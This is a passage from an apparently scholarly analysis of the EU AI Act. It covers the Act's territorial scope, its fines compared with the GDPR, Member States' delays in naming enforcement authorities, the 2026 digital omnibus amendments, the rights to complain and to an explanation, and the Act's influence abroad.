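Many critics who find the AI Act heavy-handed object to its demands on companies, which is a different complaint from Papakonstantinou and De Hert's. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real". Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a Commission estimate that certain high-risk systems each incur €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs.

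Papakonstantinou and De Hert say that brutality concerns the effect of "horizontal (broad-scope)" EU law on national systems. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain why such breadth could be a problem. The draft AI Act covered all AI systems but put duties on only a few, and by harmonising the whole field it might have stopped member states from regulating the rest. They doubted, for instance, whether France could keep its transparency rules for algorithms in the public sector. They even feared that the draft might deregulate more than it regulated, which is nearly the opposite of Raposo's complaint.

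A threat to an existing French law is more serious than a dispute over inspectors' pay, but it concerns how far a state may depart from EU rules, a question Papakonstantinou and De Hert expressly exclude from brutality. Article 2(11) of the final Act partly settles that question by letting states keep or adopt rules on AI at work that are more favourable to workers. In 2026 the EU also narrowed the Act's scope. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety, and AI in machinery now falls mainly under the machinery regulation. These changes mostly reconcile the Act with other EU laws, not with national ones.

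The AI Act applies to foreign companies only if they have a link to the EU, so the law firm Cooley overstates the Act's scope when it writes that it "applies globally". Article 2 covers providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and foreign providers and deployers whose systems' output is used in the EU. A recruitment firm in Toronto that uses AI to rank applicants for an employer in Lyon would be covered. Under Article 22, a foreign provider of high-risk AI must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before selling there. Papakonstantinou and De Hert treat this duty only as a borrowing from the GDPR, but the EU's medical devices regulation has it too.

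**Fines.** Article 99 sets ceilings as a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR works the same way. For a firm with a turnover of €2 billion, the percentage always decides:

| Infringement | Ceiling | Maximum for this firm |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | €140 million |
| AI Act: most other duties, including those for high-risk AI | €15 million or 3% | €60 million |
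| AI Act: misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million |
| GDPR: more serious infringements | €20 million or 4% | €80 million |
| GDPR: other infringements | €10 million or 2% | €40 million |

The 7% maximum, up from 6% in the draft, applies only to banned practices, although it makes the AI Act look much harsher than the GDPR. If the firm breached its duties for a high-risk recruitment tool, it would risk at most €60 million, less than for a serious breach of the GDPR. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher. Since 2026 the same has applied to small mid-caps, except for banned practices. For systems it supervises itself, the AI Office can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €274,000 a day for this firm, until the firm complies.

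Papakonstantinou and De Hert do not discuss the draft Act's fines. When they write about fines in connection with GDPR mimesis, they worry that new agencies will be too weak. They say the GDPR taught Europeans that a state agency can hear their complaints and fine offenders, and that a law copying the agency without similar powers would disappoint the public.

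## What practice shows: national enforcement, rights and influence abroad

### Naming the authorities

Member States had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the AI Act, and most missed the deadline. A week beforehand, Pinto (2025) found in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* that most were behind schedule and many had announced nothing. In early September, the Portuguese business site ECO counted seven states that had appointed an AI regulator (*Portugal is not alone*). The AI Board, where the states coordinate their work on the Act, postponed its September meeting to late October because of the delays.

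In the most recent full count, by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, nine states had both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority on 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Another twelve had only one of the two authorities, a bill or an announcement. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither authority. A few states have probably made progress since. For example, the lower house of the Polish parliament had passed its bill six days before the count.

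Other counts differ because they measure different things. Shadow AI Watch, citing the European Parliament's research service, reports that in March 2026 the Commission's official list had single points of contact for only eight states. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, from the law firm CMS, maintains that every state complied. Its total presumably includes the inspectorates that already check toys, lifts and medical devices. If so, both accounts can be true, because every state has product inspectors but many had still not decided who would supervise AI outside those products, such as recruitment software.

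### What the states chose

All nine states that had finished by June 2026 relied on bodies they already had. Cyprus gave every role to its communications commissioner. Finland divided the work among existing inspectorates, including its energy and medicines agencies. Ireland divided it among 15 bodies and planned a new national AI office to coordinate them. Hungary chose a government minister and its accreditation authority. Spain and Poland most clearly preferred a new specialised agency, and both were still waiting for legislation to complete their systems.

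In eleven states, the communications regulator leads supervision of the AI Act or is likely to. Only Luxembourg proposed its data protection authority as the main supervisor, though the Netherlands would give its own authority a coordinating role. Papakonstantinou and De Hert saw the GDPR's supervisory model in the draft Act, an example of what they call GDPR mimesis, but most governments have treated supervision of the final Act as a job for telecommunications and product regulators.

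These choices are hard to reconcile with the claim that EU technology law leaves states no flexibility. The Future of Life Institute describes their discretion as wide, and states have used it to build very different systems. The drawback may be uneven enforcement. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and concluded that enforcement is now a greater challenge to the single market than national rules are. The concern that national systems will adapt the Act to suit themselves is nearly the opposite of brutality.

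### Why most states were late

Missed deadlines could have several causes. Papakonstantinou and De Hert distinguish a shortage of money and staff from legal incompatibility, which they call "subtler". Missed deadlines would support their charge of brutality only if incompatibility caused them.

One comparison gives the charge some support. States were slow to designate market surveillance authorities under the AI Act. These authorities had to be fitted into national legal systems and needed powers, procedures and often a statute. The Act also required each state to list the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen. All 27 have done so, which a government can do without changing the law.

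Still, EU members routinely have to pass statutes to carry out EU law, and their parliaments are often late with directives too. The delays in Belgium and Germany prove little, because choosing an authority does not seem to have been the obstacle in either country. Belgium, Papakonstantinou and De Hert's best case under the GDPR, had still not appointed an authority in June 2026, although its governing parties had settled on the telecommunications regulator in their coalition agreement. Germany also had an obvious candidate, the Federal Network Agency, and Kroet (2025) reported that German regulators and consumer groups were urging the government to appoint an authority. Germany had held an early election in February 2025, and its new cabinet did not adopt a bill until February 2026.

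If incompatibility caused the delays, states with more existing institutions to accommodate should have been slower. The lists of rights bodies allow a crude test. Belgium, Germany and Spain each have 20 entries and Austria has 19, and none of the four had finished by June. But neither had the Czech Republic or Slovakia, with two entries each, so the pattern is too weak to show whether incompatibility was the cause.

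Resources matter for enforcement, and even the Commission, which does not have to fit into a national administration, is short of staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models. By October, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

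Agent Liability EU lists late technical standards among the Commission's reasons for postponing the Act's rules on high-risk AI. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were supposed to turn the Act's requirements for such systems into detailed specifications, and a company that follows these is presumed to comply. But the late standards don't excuse governments that missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing a regulator, because they could have done so without them.

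Overall, a mix of slow legislation, low priority and scarce resources explains the delays at least as well as incompatibility with national law does. The evidence for brutality would be stronger if a bill had stalled because the powers EU law requires clashed with a state's constitution or civil service law, but the national record offers no clear example so far.

### The digital omnibus

The Commission proposed amending the AI Act in November 2025 as part of a "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify several digital laws. The Council and the Parliament reached a provisional agreement in early May 2026. The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The amendments entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the main rules for high-risk AI would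 otherwise have started to apply.

According to the Council's announcement, republished by the EU's diplomatic service as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the amendments postpone the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into products will apply from 2 August 2028. The amendments also make some rules stricter, banning AI that creates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent from December 2026. They cut the grace period for marking AI-generated content from six months to three.

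The transfer of some providers to the AI Office is the change that matters most for the division of power. The Office could already supervise systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and since 2 August 2026 it has been their sole supervisor. The transfer also covers AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Under the exceptions listed in the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), national authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

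A national authority that suspects one of the transferred providers of an infringement can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will. The national authority must help with inspections on its territory, but any fines go to the EU budget.

The states must still maintain authorities for everything else. The transfer spares them some of the work of fitting EU law into national systems, but only by removing those systems from the process. This falls well short of the respect for national legal traditions that Papakonstantinou and De Hert asked for.

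The later dates help governments that have not yet passed their laws, and the extra year for regulatory sandboxes helps them directly. Otherwise the relief is mostly for companies, and the Council presented it as a matter of competitiveness and legal certainty. Raposo argues that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. The omnibus therefore does little about brutality in Papakonstantinou and De Hert's sense.

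### Rights for the people affected

Papakonstantinou and De Hert suggest that the EU copies the GDPR when a law's main purpose is to protect individuals. They put the draft AI Act in this group, noting that only three of its 85 articles supported innovation. Yet they acknowledge in a footnote that the draft, unlike the GDPR, gave "users" no rights. The draft also gave no rights to the people on whom companies and public bodies used AI. If a high-risk system had wrongly refused someone a benefit, that person would have had to rely on other laws.

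The final Act filled part of this gap. Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority. Under Article 86, a deployer that bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to the person affected. This right to an explanation applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

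| | Draft AI Act (2021) | Final AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to an authority | No | Yes; the authority takes it into account in its surveillance work | Yes; the authority must investigate as far as appropriate and report back |
| Court action if the authority does nothing | No | Left to other law | Yes, after three months without news |
| Explanation of a decision | No | Yes, for most listed high-risk uses | Yes, for automated decisions |
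| Compensation | No | Left to other law | Yes |

The right to complain under Article 85 of the AI Act is much weaker than its equivalent in the GDPR. A complaint is more like a tip-off than a claim, since the Act does not guarantee the complainant an answer.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act adds little in some cases, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide one. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied in an automated decision about them. Article 86 therefore matters mainly when a human makes the decision with an AI system's help, as is common in recruitment. The right also depends on the system being high-risk, and it is doubtful that anyone can make much use of it before the rules for those systems apply in December 2027.

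Smuha and Yeung (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, doubt that the Act will protect people effectively. They argue that it leaves crucial regulatory tasks to the providers of AI systems, without adequate oversight or means of redress. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, for instance, the provider assesses its own system before selling it. Articles 85 and 86 do not remove this objection, because they apply only after the provider has made that assessment, and people who never learn that an AI system was involved are unlikely to use them.

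Papakonstantinou and De Hert's warnings about delayed help and disappointed expectations have held up better than much of their legal argument. For example, an applicant who suspects that recruitment software ranked them lower because of their age could ask the employer for an explanation. They could also complain to the market surveillance authority about the software, to the data protection authority about the use of their data, and to an equality body or a court about discrimination. In some cases the AI Office would oversee the software's provider. An applicant without a lawyer could easily go to the wrong body first.

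Denmark shows how false hopes can arise. On 6 August 2026, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that EU rules on AI now applied but that Denmark had no route for complaints and had not designated national supervisors. The Future of Life Institute, however, counts Denmark among the nine states that have finished designating authorities, because a Danish law named them in 2025. Both can be right if that law covers only the parts of the AI Act that already applied in 2025, since the duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes began to apply only four days before the article appeared. Either way, a right to complain is of little use if people cannot find out where to complain.

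The 2026 amendments made one more form of protection depend on states appointing the necessary authorities. Equality bodies and other rights authorities can demand the documents that the Act requires for high-risk systems, but they must now request them from the market surveillance authority, which obtains them from the company if necessary. All 27 states have named their rights bodies, a step governments completed before they had all appointed market surveillance authorities. In a state without a market surveillance authority, rights bodies would have nobody to ask under this procedure, though they would keep any powers other laws give them.

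None of this proves that incompatibility with national law caused the problem. The EU legislator chose to make the right to complain weak, and it would be just as weak in a state whose law fitted the Act perfectly. Papakonstantinou and De Hert have better grounds for their concern about delay than for their explanation of it.

### Does the rest of the world follow?

Papakonstantinou and De Hert say little about the Brussels effect except that it might justify some brutality. Separately, they call for more research into whether other technology laws should copy the GDPR, since its protective outlook might harm Europe's approach to new technologies. They do not predict that other countries will adopt the AI Act, so the Act's reception abroad cannot prove them right or wrong. It can only show whether brutality has given the EU the influence that might justify it.

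Bradford lists several conditions for the Brussels effect, including a large market, strict rules and the capacity to enforce them. Foreign companies have little reason to care how smoothly an AI law fits Belgian administrative law, but they care whether anyone will enforce it. If a poor fit delays the appointment of regulators, EU law brutality weakens the capacity to enforce, which is one of the conditions for influence abroad.

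Almada and Radu (2024) argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the AI Act's product safety approach gives only limited protection to some of the values the EU wants to promote, including fundamental rights. If the Act became a global standard, its limits would spread with it. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, questions whether the Act fits Bradford's model at all and compares it to experimentalist governance, in which regulators revise broad goals and rules as they learn from applying them. On that view, the EU has no finished rulebook for other countries to copy.

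The laws passed since then suggest selective borrowing. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, puts special duties on "high-impact" AI and requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative, both of which resemble the EU's approach. But it has no list of banned practices, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that also classifies AI by risk. Japan's law of May 2025, by contrast, promotes AI and contains no penalties. Canada's bill on high-impact AI lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. The idea of sorting AI by risk has clearly spread, though resemblance alone cannot show that a country took it from the EU. The EU's enforcement system has spread much less.

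The Brussels effect can also work through companies, without other countries passing similar laws. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, while Meta refused. Developers usually train and test a model once for all markets, so some of the safety work done to meet these commitments probably benefits users outside the EU. But companies can also treat the EU separately. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from the EU and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment.

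The EU no longer seems to rely only on the Brussels effect, which is supposed to work through its market without anyone else's agreement. It is also using ordinary diplomacy. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised in autumn 2026 to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite resistance from the United States. The EU has also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

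The EU's head start has also shrunk, which matters because Papakonstantinou and De Hert argue for tolerating brutality partly on the grounds that speed is needed. South Korea adopted its AI law about six months after the EU adopted the AI Act, but began applying it almost two years before the EU's main rules for high-risk systems are due to start.
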